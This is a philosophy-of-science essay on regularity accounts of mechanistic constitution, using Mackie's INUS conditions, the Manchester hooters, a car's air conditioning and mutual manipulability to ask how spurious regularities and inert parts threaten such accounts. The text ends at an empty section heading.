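# Spurious regularities and inert parts as counterexamples to regularity accounts of mechanistic constitution

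## How a regularity account defines the working parts of a mechanism

Mechanistic constitution is the relation between the behaviour of a whole system and the activities of the parts that underlie it. Neuroscientists, biologists and engineers often explain what a system does by describing what its parts do and how they fit together. But an eye or a neural network contains plenty of material that contributes nothing to the behaviour being explained. A regularity account is one attempt by philosophers of science to state what separates the working parts from the rest. On this account, a part is a working part if its activity is a non-redundant member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the behaviour, and if that activity takes place where and when the behaviour does.

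The account is based on regularity theories of causation and may share their best-known problem. Two things can regularly go together although neither causes the other, as when factory hooters sound in Manchester and workers in London then go home. Such a regularity is called spurious even though it really holds, and it usually results from a shared cause. If there are also spurious regularities inside systems, a regularity account might count things that merely accompany the mechanism as working parts.

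### Phenomena, parts and constituents

In *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), the philosopher Couch takes as his main example the human eye's ability to tell colours apart. This ability is the phenomenon, meaning the behaviour to be explained. Light passes through the pupil and strikes the rods and cones, the receptor cells at the back of the eye. Pigment molecules in those cells react to the light and set off a neural signal that leaves through the optic nerve. The receptors are constituents of colour discrimination, meaning parts whose activity belongs to the mechanism for it. Waste products floating through the inner eye are also parts of the eye in the spatial sense, but the eye would tell red from green just as well without them. Constitutive relevance is the relation that the receptors' activity has to colour discrimination and that the waste lacks.

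Whether something is a constituent, or working part, of a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. The lens focuses light, and Couch points out that one can understand how the eye picks up information from light without understanding the focusing system at all. The lens would matter, however, for explaining sharp vision. Couch also quotes a remark by Robert Cummins, an earlier philosopher of functional explanation, that glial cells are certainly part of the brain, but that it is open to question whether they are part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it.

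Couch wanted to define the constitution relation itself. The leading proposal was Carl Craver's mutual manipulability account, on which experimenters can change the whole by changing the part and change the part by changing the whole. Couch thought this account described only the evidence for the relation.

### Why constitution is not causation

When someone flips a switch and a light comes on, the flip and the light's coming on are separate events, and the flip comes first. The receptors that are active when an eye discriminates colours are inside the eye, and their activity happens at the same time as the discriminating. Baumgartner and Casini draw a similar contrast in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. Causes do not overlap with their effects and come before them, and effects depend on causes but not the reverse. Constituents are parts of the whole whose behaviour they constitute.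 They overlap with it in space and time, and the dependence runs both ways. Couch adds that a mechanism guarantees its capacity in a stronger sense than a cause guarantees its effect. Once the mechanism is in place, nothing further has to happen for the capacity to be present.

Philosophers disagree about whether constitution is a causal relation. Craver and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a constituent is whatever lies causally between a phenomenon's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this makes constitutive explanation just a kind of causal explanation. Couch and Harbecke, the two philosophers who have done most to develop the regularity account, both treat constitution as non-causal. A regularity theorist of causation can use order in time to tell a cause from its effect, but a constituent doesn't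 come before or after its phenomenon, so a regularity theorist of constitution has to use the relation of part to whole to tell them apart.

### The logic of the house fire

The logical core of the account comes from Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965). In his example, experts conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit, together with inflammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler, was enough to produce the fire (there are surely other conditions, which the example leaves out), and the other two conditions would not have produced a fire without it. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no inflammable material nearby, or if there had been a good automatic sprinkler in the right spot. It was also not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started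 one.

A minimally sufficient condition is a combination of factors that suffices for an outcome but would no longer suffice if any factor were removed. For example, a short circuit, inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler together form a minimally sufficient condition for a fire. If a green front door is added, the combination still suffices but is not minimal, because the other factors suffice without it.

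Now suppose that fires in this house start in only two ways. Then a fire occurs exactly when the following holds:

(short-circuit and inflammable material and no sprinkler) or (overturned stove and inflammable material and no sprinkler)

This is a minimally necessary disjunction, which is a list of alternative sufficient conditions. One of them holds whenever the outcome occurs, and this would no longer be true if any item were removed. The word "minimally" matters if the house also has a smoke alarm that never sounds without a fire but sometimes stays silent because its battery is flat. The alarm sounding is sufficient for a fire, and it is trivially minimal because it is a single factor, so one could add "or the alarm sounds" to the list. But every fire that sets off the alarm started with the short-circuit or the stove, so the list already covers it and the alarm can be removed. The short-circuit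 has to stay because some short-circuit fires happen while the battery is flat.

Whether an item is redundant depends on the factor set, meaning the factors the list is allowed to mention. The alarm is redundant if the set includes the stove. If the stove is left out, the alarm is the only item that covers any stove fires, so removing it would leave those fires uncovered.

Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of an outcome P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A alone nor X alone is sufficient. In the example, A is the short-circuit, X is the inflammable material with no sprinkler, and Y is the whole alternative that begins with the stove. Mackie first wrote "necessary part" and then qualified it, because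 some other factor K, such as a dropped match, might combine with X just as well. A is therefore not strictly necessary, but it still counts because X needs something added to it and A is what was added.

Mackie's formula lists all the minimally sufficient conditions of an outcome, and the alarm would stay on that list. Later regularity theorists are stricter. Baumgartner and Falk argue in *Boolean Difference-Making* that a modern regularity theory needs non-redundancy to escape the problems of Hume's and Mill's versions, because only dependence structures from which no element can be eliminated track causation. The regularity approach also assumes that some condition, however complicated, is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. If fires sometimes broke out without a sufficient condition, no such list would be complete.

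### From causes to constituents

Couch extends the INUS idea from causes to parts. A relevant part of a structure is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is unnecessary but sufficient for some capacity. The receptors are insufficient because they do not discriminate colours by themselves, but non-redundant because the rest of the mechanism would not suffice without them. The whole mechanism is sufficient for telling colours apart, but unnecessary because another individual might do so with different machinery.

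Couch illustrates this with a structure ABCD that has a capacity F. On the occasion in question, only A, B and C are needed for F, and D plays no role. As with the green front door, ABCD suffices for F, but so does ABC. A, B and C are therefore the "inus components" for F, the mechanism is ABC together with its organisation, and an explanation of F should leave D out. The example is easy because Couch stipulates that D is idle. In a laboratory, researchers would have to work this out from which combinations of parts occur with F and which occur without it.

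Spare parts seem to pose a difficulty. Suppose that one kidney filters some blood, and that the other would have filtered it had the first failed. The first kidney then seems unnecessary. Couch replies that the necessity concerns what actually happened. On that occasion the first kidney did the filtering, and its role in the process could not be eliminated, whatever the other might have done. The reply seems right about kidneys, but it depends on a judgement about which kidney did the filtering, and we cannot infer that from the fact that either would have sufficed.

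Where Couch speaks of particular occasions, Harbecke, who has defended a regularity account in a series of papers since 2010, speaks of types. A type is a kind of activity in a kind of thing, such as the activation of a certain receptor, and its instances are the regions of space and time in which that activity goes on. A type φ constitutes a type ψ if and only if three clauses hold. (Letters written side by side mean "and", and ∨ means "or".)

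1. *Minimal sufficiency.* φ belongs to a conjunction φX₁ that is minimally sufficient for ψ. Whenever φ occurs together with its companions X₁, ψ occurs too, and no member of the conjunction is superfluous.
2. *Minimal necessity of the disjunction.* φX₁ is one item in a list φX₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₙ of minimally sufficient conditions for ψ. Whenever ψ occurs, something on the list occurs, and every item on it earns its place.
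3. *Mutual overlap.* When φ and X₁ occur together, their instances are part of an instance of ψ, and that instance of ψ is in turn part of the instances of φ and X₁ taken together. The phenomenon happens where and when its mechanism does, and takes up no more room than the complete mechanism.

Long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons, shows why the second clause allows alternatives. In one area of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, it depends on the activation of NMDA receptors, but in a neighbouring area some forms of it do not. NMDA receptor activation is therefore not necessary for long-term potentiation in general. It can still be a constituent, because it is a non-redundant member of one condition on the list and the receptors are located at the connections that are strengthened.

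To establish such a claim, researchers compare a situation in which the candidate part is active with one in which it is inactive, and check whether the phenomenon differs. The comparison is evidence for the claim only if the situations match in the other relevant respects, a requirement Harbecke calls homogeneity. He grants that researchers can never be certain they have met it, because any real experiment has too many possible confounders to control. He regards this as a practical limit on what researchers can find out, not a fault in the definition.

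### Correlates outside the system, inert parts inside it

A regularity account has to exclude two different kinds of thing from a mechanism's working parts. One is a correlate outside the system. If a light meter sits beside someone taking a colour test under a flickering lamp, its needle jumps whenever light reaches the person's eyes, because the lamp causes both. The needle's movements may track the activity of the receptors perfectly, but nobody would call the needle a part of the mechanism of colour vision.

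Harbecke relies mainly on the third clause to exclude outside correlates. The needle's movement does not overlap with the eye's discrimination of colours, so it cannot constitute that discrimination, however regular the connection. He also excludes such correlates because varying them makes no detectable difference to the phenomenon. Pushing the needle by hand, for example, does not change anyone's colour vision. He counts these cases as unproblematic. Couch has no separate clause about overlap, but he begins with the parts of a given structure and asks which of them are relevant, so the needle is never a candidate.

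An inert part inside the system is harder to exclude, because the overlap clause does not rule out anything that really is inside. Some inert parts have no connection with the mechanism at all, like the waste drifting through the eye. Others are affected by the mechanism but contribute nothing to it. These are epiphenomenal parts, which Craver calls "sterile effects". One of his examples, which Baumgartner and Casini quote, is the change in blood flow that brain scanners detect while a person performs a mental task. The change routinely accompanies the task and happens inside the brain, but Craver holds that preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent the person from doing the task.

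Only the two redundancy clauses are left to exclude such parts. The first is supposed to remove idle parts like Couch's D or the waste in the eye, because a conjunction that suffices without them is not *minimally* sufficient with them. The second is supposed to remove parts like the blood flow. Suppose that a particular pattern of blood flow occurs only when the person is doing the task. That pattern then suffices for the task by itself, as the alarm did for the fire, so the first clause does not exclude it. The regularity theorist hopes that the neural conditions on the list already cover every case in which the blood flow changes, so that the blood flow can be removed as the alarm was.

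### Components, circuits, ablations and patches

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations, and the intermediate numbers are called its activations. A network component is anything in the network that might be a constituent of its behaviour, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in a text), or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour, such as answering arithmetic questions. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the search for such mechanisms to neuroscience, where researchers alter the brain one part at a time to learn what each part contributes.

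Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with a value from another input, which removes its normal contribution. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner connect interventions with a theory of causation that rejects regularity views, but a regularity theorist can use them too, since an ablation can supply the case in which one factor is missing and the others are present. Such cases matter especially in a network because every component lies inside it. If the phenomenon is something the whole network does, the overlap clause rules out no components, and we have only the redundancy clauses to separate working parts from inert ones.

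## Factory hooters in Manchester and workers in London

The hooter example goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1921. Mackie developed it in detail in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), and it became the most famous counterexample to regularity theories of causation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*, 2021), the Manchester hooters sound a moment before the Londoners leave work, and both happen because it is five o'clock.

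Mill could answer simpler cases, such as cocks crowing before sunrise, by denying that the succession is a law of nature. He reserved that title for the most general regularities, which subsume the rest. This reply doesn't help with the hooters, because Mackie derives the connection between Manchester and London from two regularities that a regularity theorist has to accept as causal.

### Why the hooters count as a cause on Mackie's theory

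The Manchester hooters sound if and only if either it is five o'clock and the Manchester equipment is in order, or something else sets them off. The Londoners leave if and only if either it is five o'clock and the right conditions hold in London, or they have some other reason to leave. Mackie's London conditions include automatic devices that set off London's own hooters at five.

1. The Manchester hooters are sounding. So either it is five o'clock or something else has set them off.
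2. Nothing else has set them off. So it is five o'clock.
3. The London conditions hold, and together with its being five o'clock they are enough to make the Londoners stop work.
4. So the Londoners stop work.

Three conditions therefore together suffice for the Londoners to leave work: the Manchester hooters sound, nothing else has set them off, and the London conditions hold. Mackie accepts that this combination is "unconditionally followed by the Londoners stopping work".

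None of the three conditions is superfluous. Without the hooters, it might be midnight. If something else could have set the hooters off, it might be three o'clock and the noise might come from a fire drill. Without the London conditions, the devices in London might be broken. The combination isn't necessary, because a power cut could also send the Londoners home. The Manchester hooters are therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving. Since all three conditions hold on the day, Mackie's theory gives no further ground for denying that the hooters are a cause.

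The combination leaves out the time of day. If we add that it is five o'clock, the hooters become redundant, because the time and the London conditions suffice without them. But Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, points out that Mackie requires only one true set of sufficient conditions in which the candidate cause is not redundant. Strevens regards this as a great strength when there are backup causes. Suppose a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while his grandmother stands by to break it if he misses. His throw is redundant in any description that includes her readiness, but it still counts as a cause, because a description that leaves her out also suffices for the breakage. Unfortunately, we can leave out the time of day in the same way, and then the hooters count as a cause too.

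### Causal priority and fixity

Mackie concluded that his regularity theory was at best incomplete and lacked an account of what he called causal priority. Order in time does not provide one, because the Manchester hooters sound before the Londoners leave work. As a first approximation, Mackie proposed that one event is causally prior to another if an agent could in principle have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the London hooters would keep the Londoners at work, but silencing the Manchester hooters would not.

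This gives the right answer, but it has serious drawbacks for a regularity theorist. Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, objects that agency and manipulation seem to presuppose causation, so they cannot help to define it. He adds that causes differ from effects even where no human could intervene, as in volcanic eruptions on Saturn.

Mackie's final version does not refer to agents. One event is causally prior to another if there was a time at which the first was fixed and the second was not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie did not think that this analysis succeeded. Strevens notes that Mackie admitted his solution to the hooter problem would not work in a completely deterministic world. If the state of the world in the morning already settles what will happen at five, the hooters and the Londoners' departure are both fixed by then, and there is no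 time at which only one of them is. Yet we would still distinguish a cause from a mere accompaniment in such a world. The admission is especially awkward because regularity theories are usually theories of deterministic causation. Fixity also looks unpromising for constitution, since the activity of a part and the behaviour of the whole happen at the same time.

Strevens's solution starts from facts about physical influence. He retells the story with a horn on each side of the Bosphorus. The horns sound at the same moment and each summons the soldiers on its own side, but the sound doesn't carry across the water. The sufficient set may include only conditions that describe an influence on the soldiers' assembly, a law behind such an influence, or the background that the law needs. This excludes the horn on the far side. Strevens also keeps the test for redundancy, because influence alone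 is too common. Even a bystander's gravitational pull slightly affects how a poison works.

This deals with the hooters, but only by taking causal connections for granted, as Strevens acknowledges. A similar move would be a problem for a regularity account of constitution, because if we had to know which parts contribute to the phenomenon before applying the test, we could not use the test to explain what contributing consists in.

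### Removing the hooters from the list

In 2001 Graßhoff and May proposed a repair that uses only regularities. They required the list of alternatives to be a minimally necessary disjunction, as Harbecke's second clause does for constitution.

Baumgartner shows how the repair works on a structure with five factors. For the hooter case, assume that the equipment in both cities is always in order, and let the letters stand for the following:

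- C: it is five o'clock
- A: the Manchester hooters sound
- B: the Londoners leave
- D: there is a fire drill in Manchester, which also sets off the hooters
- E: there is a power cut in London, which also makes the Londoners leave

C, D and E can occur in any combination, and they settle whether A and B occur. This leaves eight possible situations.

| Situation | C: five o'clock | D: fire drill | E: power cut | A: hooters sound | B: Londoners leave |
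|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no |

The hooters sound without a fire drill in situations 3 and 4, and the Londoners leave in both. "A without D" is therefore sufficient for B. It is also minimal. The hooters alone are not sufficient, because in situation 6 a drill sets them off and nobody in London moves. The absence of a drill is not sufficient either, as situation 8 shows. The full list of minimally sufficient conditions for B is then:

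(A without D) or C or E

One of these holds exactly when the Londoners leave. The question is whether the list still covers every departure if we shorten it.

If we remove "A without D", the remaining "C or E" is still necessary for B, because the Londoners leave only in situations 1 to 5 and 7, and in each of these it is five o'clock or there is a power cut. "A without D" is therefore redundant.

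Removing the clock instead of the hooters leaves "(A without D) or E". This fails in situation 2, where a fire drill (D) takes place at five o'clock (C) and there is no power cut (E). The Londoners leave, but "A without D" is false because there is a drill, and E is false too. Removing the power cut also fails, because in situation 7 it is the only reason the Londoners leave. The list can therefore be shortened only to "C or E", which does not include the hooters.

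Whenever the hooters sound without a drill, it is five o'clock, but it can also be five o'clock during a drill. The Londoners go home at five whether or not Manchester is having a drill, so the clock accounts for every departure that "A without D" accounts for, as well as some that "A without D" misses.

The same step also removes coincidences. Baumgartner's *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* gives an example in which the Titanic's junior wireless operator lit a Havana cigar only once in his life, moments before the ship struck the iceberg. His lighting a cigar is then always followed by a shipwreck. But the list of sufficient conditions for shipwrecks also includes collisions with icebergs, which already cover the one wreck that followed the cigar, so lighting the cigar is redundant and can be removed from the list.

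The repair also removes some genuine causes. If the Earth's rotation brings about five o'clock, and five o'clock is on the list for the Londoners' leaving, then the rotation adds nothing to that list. In his earlier paper, Baumgartner restores such causes by defining an indirect cause as one that leads to the effect through a chain of direct causes.

### What the repair needs from the world

The case against the hooters rests on situation 2, which is ruled out if Manchester never holds fire drills (D). Only situations 3, 4, 7 and 8 are then left, and in all of them the hooters sound (A) exactly when it is five o'clock (C). "A or E" therefore covers every departure, as "C or E" does, and neither can be shortened. The original problem returns because there is no logical reason to prefer the clock to the hooters.

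At least one drill has to happen at five o'clock when London has no power cut. If drills happen only in the mornings, situations 1 and 2 never arise, and "the hooters sound without a drill" is again true exactly when it is five o'clock. If drills happen at five only when London also has a power cut, "(A without D) or E" still covers every departure. Baumgartner requires only that the deciding situation occur at some time in the history of the world, even if it hasn't happened yet or nobody observes it.

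If London never has a power cut, the Londoners leave exactly when it is five o'clock. "B or D" is then as good an account of the Manchester hooters as "C or D", which would make the Londoners' departure a cause of the hooters. This is why Baumgartner holds that each effect needs at least two alternative causes. When there are two, we can infer the effect from either cause, but we can't infer from the effect which cause occurred. He uses this difference to tell causes from effects.

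Baumgartner concedes that the repair has a limit. He imagines an almost empty universe with only three types of event, a common cause and its two effects. Each occurs if and only if the other two do, and there are no other factors to add to the analysis. The regularity between the two effects is spurious, but minimising cannot remove it. He replies that our world is far more complicated, and that regularity theories are not meant for toy worlds. He even suspects that such a world would contain no determinate causal relations at all.

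The reply is fairly convincing for Manchester and London, where many things could set off a hooter or send people home, but less so for small or carefully built systems. In these, one component may follow another without exception, as with two perfectly correlated neurons in a network. The theorist then has to identify a further factor that could make one occur without the other, and may not find one.

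### Adding the missing factor

Even where the deciding situation occurs, researchers may have left the decisive factor out of their analysis. Imagine investigators who record hooters, fire drills, power cuts and departures, but have no clocks. They find that "A without D" suffices for B and that E does too. They also find departures that neither condition explains, namely the ones that take place during drills at five o'clock. They therefore write

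(A without D) or E or Y

where Y stands for causes they have not yet found. The hooters seem to make a difference to the Londoners. When the investigators buy a clock and add C to their factor set, they can account for every departure, and "A without D" turns out to be redundant.

The placeholder Y is essential. Andreas and Günther, two philosophers who have built on Baumgartner's theory, leave it out and claim that "(A without D) or E" is equivalent to B as long as C is not in the factor set. That can't be right, because the Londoners still leave during a drill at five o'clock, whether or not anyone records the time, and the shorter list doesn't cover that departure. The mistake does not affect their main argument, but omitting Y hides the sign that investigators should keep looking.

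Baumgartner adds a permanence requirement to deal with incomplete factor sets. A factor is a cause only if it belongs to a minimally necessary disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions, and continues to do so under every suitable enlargement of the factor set. The hooters fail this requirement because they become redundant once the time of day is added to the set. Its being five o'clock can still count as a cause, as long as no further factor makes it redundant.

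No finite investigation can establish permanence, because permanence is a claim about every possible enlargement. Sometimes, however, investigators have reason to suspect a common cause before they find it, because the members of a sufficient condition can never all be false together. Baumgartner credits this point to May. The two members of "A without D" could both be false only if the hooters stayed silent during a fire drill, but drills set off the hooters. Conditions that work together as a genuine cause are not usually tied to each other in this way. For example, a house can lack both a short-circuit and inflammable material.

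The word "suitable" creates a difficulty for constitution. Baumgartner excludes new factors whose relation to the existing ones is stronger than causation, such as logical dependence, constitution or the relation of part to whole. Otherwise, adding a redescription of a real cause could make that cause look redundant. But a regularity account of constitution relates a phenomenon to its own parts, so it has to include both in one set of factors, which the rule forbids. It needs a narrower rule, for example one that allows parts of the system alongside the phenomenon but forbids two descriptions of the same part.

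### Regularities that run backwards

It later turned out that shortening each list separately does not remove every redundancy. Baumgartner and Falk give the example of a city with a wind farm and a nuclear plant. Two regularities describe how the city works:

- The city has power if and only if the wind farm is operational and there is wind, or the nuclear plant is operational.
- An alarm goes off if and only if the wind farm or the nuclear plant is not operational.

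One spurious regularity here is of the same kind as the hooters. Whenever the alarm is silent, the city has power. Graßhoff and May's repair removes it, because the plants and the wind already account for every occasion on which the city has power. But a further regularity survives:

- The nuclear plant is operational if and only if the wind farm is not operational and the city has power, or the alarm is silent.

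This regularity is true. If the wind farm is down and the city still has power, the power must come from the nuclear plant, and if the alarm is silent, both plants are operational. We also cannot shorten it, because only the silent alarm covers the case where both plants are operational, and only the first alternative covers the case where only the nuclear plant is operational. On all earlier versions of the theory, including Baumgartner's own, the city's power supply therefore counts as a cause of the nuclear plant's being operational. Baumgartner and Falk generated causal structures at random and found such backward regularities in about 35 per cent of them, so the problem is not confined to odd examples.

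They solve this by removing redundancies from the whole set of regularities as well as from each one. The regularity about the nuclear plant follows logically from the other two, so we lose nothing by dropping it. Neither of the other two can be dropped without loss. A regularity is a candidate for causal interpretation only if it belongs to some set that describes the factors completely and contains no redundancies.

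This test also depends on the factor set. If nobody records the wind, the city's power supply varies in ways that the remaining factors do not explain. The first regularity is then no longer available, so the backward regularity looks indispensable. Recording the wind shows that the backward regularity is dispensable, so Baumgartner and Falk keep the demand for permanence.

Baumgartner and Falk also assume that a complete record of what happens always corresponds to exactly one causal structure. They call this causal uniqueness. Some sets of observations fit two causal structures equally well, and we cannot accept both. If causal uniqueness holds, any such ambiguity is due to missing factors. Baumgartner and Falk do not try to prove the assumption, and they accept that their theory would not apply to a world in which it was false.

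A milder ambiguity matters more for inert parts. Suppose that a clock and a manual switch can each sound the London hooters, and that the workers leave when the hooters sound or the power fails. The same observations fit a different structure, in which the workers respond directly to the clock and the switch, and the hooters are a by-product with no effect on them. Baumgartner and Falk say that every deterministic causal chain has an alternative of this kind. The observations can't distinguish the two structures unless we add factors, such as a fault in the hooters' wiring. The hooters were a link in the chain if the workers stay at their benches when the wiring fails, and a by-product if they leave anyway.

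On this theory, whether one thing causes another depends on the whole network of regularities around it, and only a complete record of those regularities would make a causal inference certain. Baumgartner and Falk admit that such records are probably never available outside artificial cases. They think causal conclusions become better supported the longer they hold up as researchers add factors, which seems a fair description of how science usually proceeds.

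### The dilemma of Andreas and Günther

Andreas and Günther argued in 2024 that Baumgartner's 2013 theory of what causes what on particular occasions rests on two assumptions that can conflict.

Baumgartner makes two assumptions. The first is that every type of effect has at least two alternative causes, which he needs in order to tell causes from effects by regularities alone. The second is that a model of a particular case is complete, which he needs because an incomplete model can make an inactive backup look like a cause.

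A lamp runs on the mains, and a backup generator stands ready to start only if the mains fails. The lamp is on if and only if the mains is on or the generator is ready, and neither condition is redundant. When both conditions hold, a model with only these three factors would count the generator's readiness as a cause of the light, although the generator has not started. To get the right answer, the model has to include current in the mains line and current in the generator line as intermediate steps. There is no current in the generator line in this case, so no active route leads from the generator to the lamp.

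But the fuller model adds the regularity that current flows in the mains line if and only if the mains is on. Because this effect has a single cause, the regularity is symmetric and doesn't distinguish cause from effect. Baumgartner would ordinarily have us add factors until a second cause appears, but a complete model leaves none to add. He can then give up completeness and risk the wrong verdict about the generator, or keep it and stipulate the direction of causation, in which case he no longer defines causation in wholly non-causal terms.

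Andreas and Günther acknowledge that their own earlier theory has the same problem. Their new theory takes the direction of the laws as given, so they give up the reductive aim for the time being, though they do not think it hopeless. A small model might be an abstraction from a larger one in which every effect has several causes, and the larger model could then supply the direction. Baumgartner had similarly suggested in passing that a simple diagram might show only a fragment of a more complex structure. This seems the most natural solution, but it still needs a rule for when leaving out factors is harmless.

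The problem of direction in this dilemma is less serious for a regularity account of constitution, because the relation of part to whole already distinguishes a constituent from its phenomenon. The problem of completeness is harder to avoid. A machine or an organ has a limited number of parts, and if two of them never vary independently, there may be no third part whose inclusion would separate them. Researchers would then have to look for outside influences, such as damage or unusual inputs, that affect one part but not the other.

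## The air conditioning in a moving car

Two parts of a machine can run together although only one of them contributes to a given phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini (2017) give the example of a car. The phenomenon is the car's cruising, and its constituents are the running engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle, and the turning wheels. The engine also drives the air conditioning, which does nothing to move the car. The ashtray has no causal connection with the drive train.

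The overlap clause excludes the Manchester hooters but not these two, because both are inside the car. The air conditioning is the harder one to exclude, because it is a sterile effect and starts and stops with the engine.

In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel describe an amplifier with the same pattern. Its two transistors constitute the amplification. A heat sink on the first transistor corresponds to the air conditioning, and a broken, detached heat sink corresponds to the ashtray. The car is the clearer example, because a working heat sink keeps its transistor from overheating and so may help keep the amplifier running.

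### The hooter argument inside the car

The hooter argument also applies to the car, though Baumgartner and Casini do not use the car against regularity accounts. Suppose the driver always leaves the air conditioning switched on, and it runs whenever the engine or a spare battery powers it. Let "the drive train is engaged" mean that the car is in gear and its wheels are free to turn. The car cruises exactly when the engine is running and the drive train is engaged.

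We can then infer the cruise from the air conditioning, much as Mackie inferred the Londoners' departure from the hooters:

1. The air conditioning is running. So the engine or the battery is supplying it with power.
2. The battery is not supplying power. So the engine is running.
3. The drive train is engaged. So the car is cruising.

The three conditions together suffice for the cruise, and none is superfluous. If the air conditioning were off, the engine would be off too. Without the condition that the battery is off, the car might be parked with its engine off. Without the condition that the drive train is engaged, the engine might be idling in neutral. The air conditioning is therefore part of a minimally sufficient condition for the cruise, and it is inside the car.

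Whether it survives Harbecke's second clause, which requires a minimally necessary disjunction, depends on which situations occur. Four situations are possible when the drive train is engaged.

| Situation | Engine runs | Battery supplies power | Air conditioning runs | Car cruises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

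The list of minimally sufficient conditions for the cruise is:

(engine and drive train) or (air conditioning and no battery power and drive train)

The air conditioning is redundant because, if we remove it from the list, the engine still covers situations 1 and 2, the only ones in which the car cruises. The engine is not redundant, because the air conditioning alone misses situation 1.

Suppose the battery supplies power only when the engine is off. Then Situation 1 never occurs, and either the engine or the air conditioning alone covers every cruise. There is therefore as much reason to count the air conditioning as a constituent as there is to count the engine.

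This problem is easy to fix in an ordinary car, because drivers sometimes switch the air conditioning off. Even one drive with it off distinguishes the two, since the engine is running and the air conditioning is not. Inert parts without a switch are harder to exclude. A decorative disc bolted to the crankshaft turns whenever the engine turns, and if nobody ever unbolts it, no regularity distinguishes the engine from the disc.

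Harbecke's overlap clause does not help here, although it also requires that the phenomenon take up no more room than the complete mechanism. If the cruise takes place partly in the engine, the disc and the drive train fail the clause, because they do not fill the space that the cruise occupies. But to know that the cruise takes place in the engine and not in the disc, we would already have to know which of them is a working part. If the cruise instead occupies the whole car, the engine and the drive train fail too, because they leave out the seats.

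The argument also depends on how we describe the drive train. Baumgartner and Casini list the turning of the wheels as a constituent. If the tyres grip the road, turning wheels suffice for the cruise, so the engine is redundant in any condition that includes them. The engine counts as non-redundant only if we describe the drive train as "engaged" rather than "turning", and defenders of a regularity account need to give a reason for preferring that description.

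### Mutual manipulability and sterile effects

Craver meant his mutual manipulability account to use experiments to exclude sterile effects. Researchers change the part to see whether the phenomenon changes, then change the phenomenon to see whether the part does. The engine passes both tests. When the driver takes a foot off the accelerator, the engine slows and so does the car. When more friction acts on the moving car, the engine works harder.

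The air conditioning passes only one of the two tests. Stopping the car by stopping the engine also stops the air conditioning, but switching off the air conditioning does not stop the car. The example ignores the power a real compressor takes from the engine. The ashtray fails both tests. For Craver, the fact that changing a sterile effect does not change the phenomenon is enough to exclude it from the mechanism.

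Craver's official statement is weaker than that. Under it, a part is irrelevant only if manipulation fails in both directions. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich confirm that the criterion doesn't settle cases where manipulation works in only one direction, as with the air conditioning. They also insist that Craver offered only a sufficient condition for being a constituent. Baumgartner and Casini reply that he repeatedly used it to exclude parts, which a merely sufficient condition cannot do. They seem to be right, at least about how Craver used the account.

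### Why nobody can intervene on the cruise alone

The main objection to mutual manipulability is more fundamental, and Baumgartner and Gebharter set it out in detail in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. Craver borrows his notion of intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on one thing, made to test its influence on another, must not affect the second by any separate route. Otherwise the second might change for reasons unrelated to the first.

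Suppose that someone tries to intervene on the cruise to see whether the engine changes.

1. The cruise cannot change unless at least one of its constituents changes. Philosophers express this by saying that the phenomenon supervenes on its constituents.
2. Suppose that the constituent that changes is the engine. The cruise did not cause this change, because a whole does not cause the behaviour of its own parts.
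3. So the intervention reached the cruise and the engine by separate routes, and it was not ideal.

The same reasoning applies to every phenomenon and constituent, so if mutual manipulability requires ideal interventions, nothing is a constituent of anything. One could avoid this by allowing wholes and parts to cause each other, but constitution would then be a form of causation, a view most philosophers of mechanism reject.

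An intervention that changes two things by separate routes is a common cause of both changes, and common causes also made the hooters misleading. Turning off the ignition stops the cruise, the engine and the air conditioning, but the fact that they all stop does not show which of them are constituents. Baumgartner and Casini argue that for any model with constitutive relations, a model with only common causes predicts the same experimental results. They extend the point to Harbecke's comparison of matched situations and conclude that no single experiment can establish constitution.

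A contributor to the online discussion *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* defends Craver by pointing out that he defined a special kind of intervention for constitution. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this makes no difference, because Bert Leuridan had shown that every intervention of Craver's kind is also one of Woodward's.

Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention may also change whatever its target supervenes on. This makes interventions on the cruise possible again, but Baumgartner and colleagues point out that the relaxed definition can't be used to define constitution. To know whether an intervention may change the engine along with the cruise, we would first have to know that the cruise supervenes on the engine, and therefore that the engine is a constituent. They avoid this circularity by adding a further restriction on interventions, called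 horizontal surgicality.

### The No De-Coupling theory

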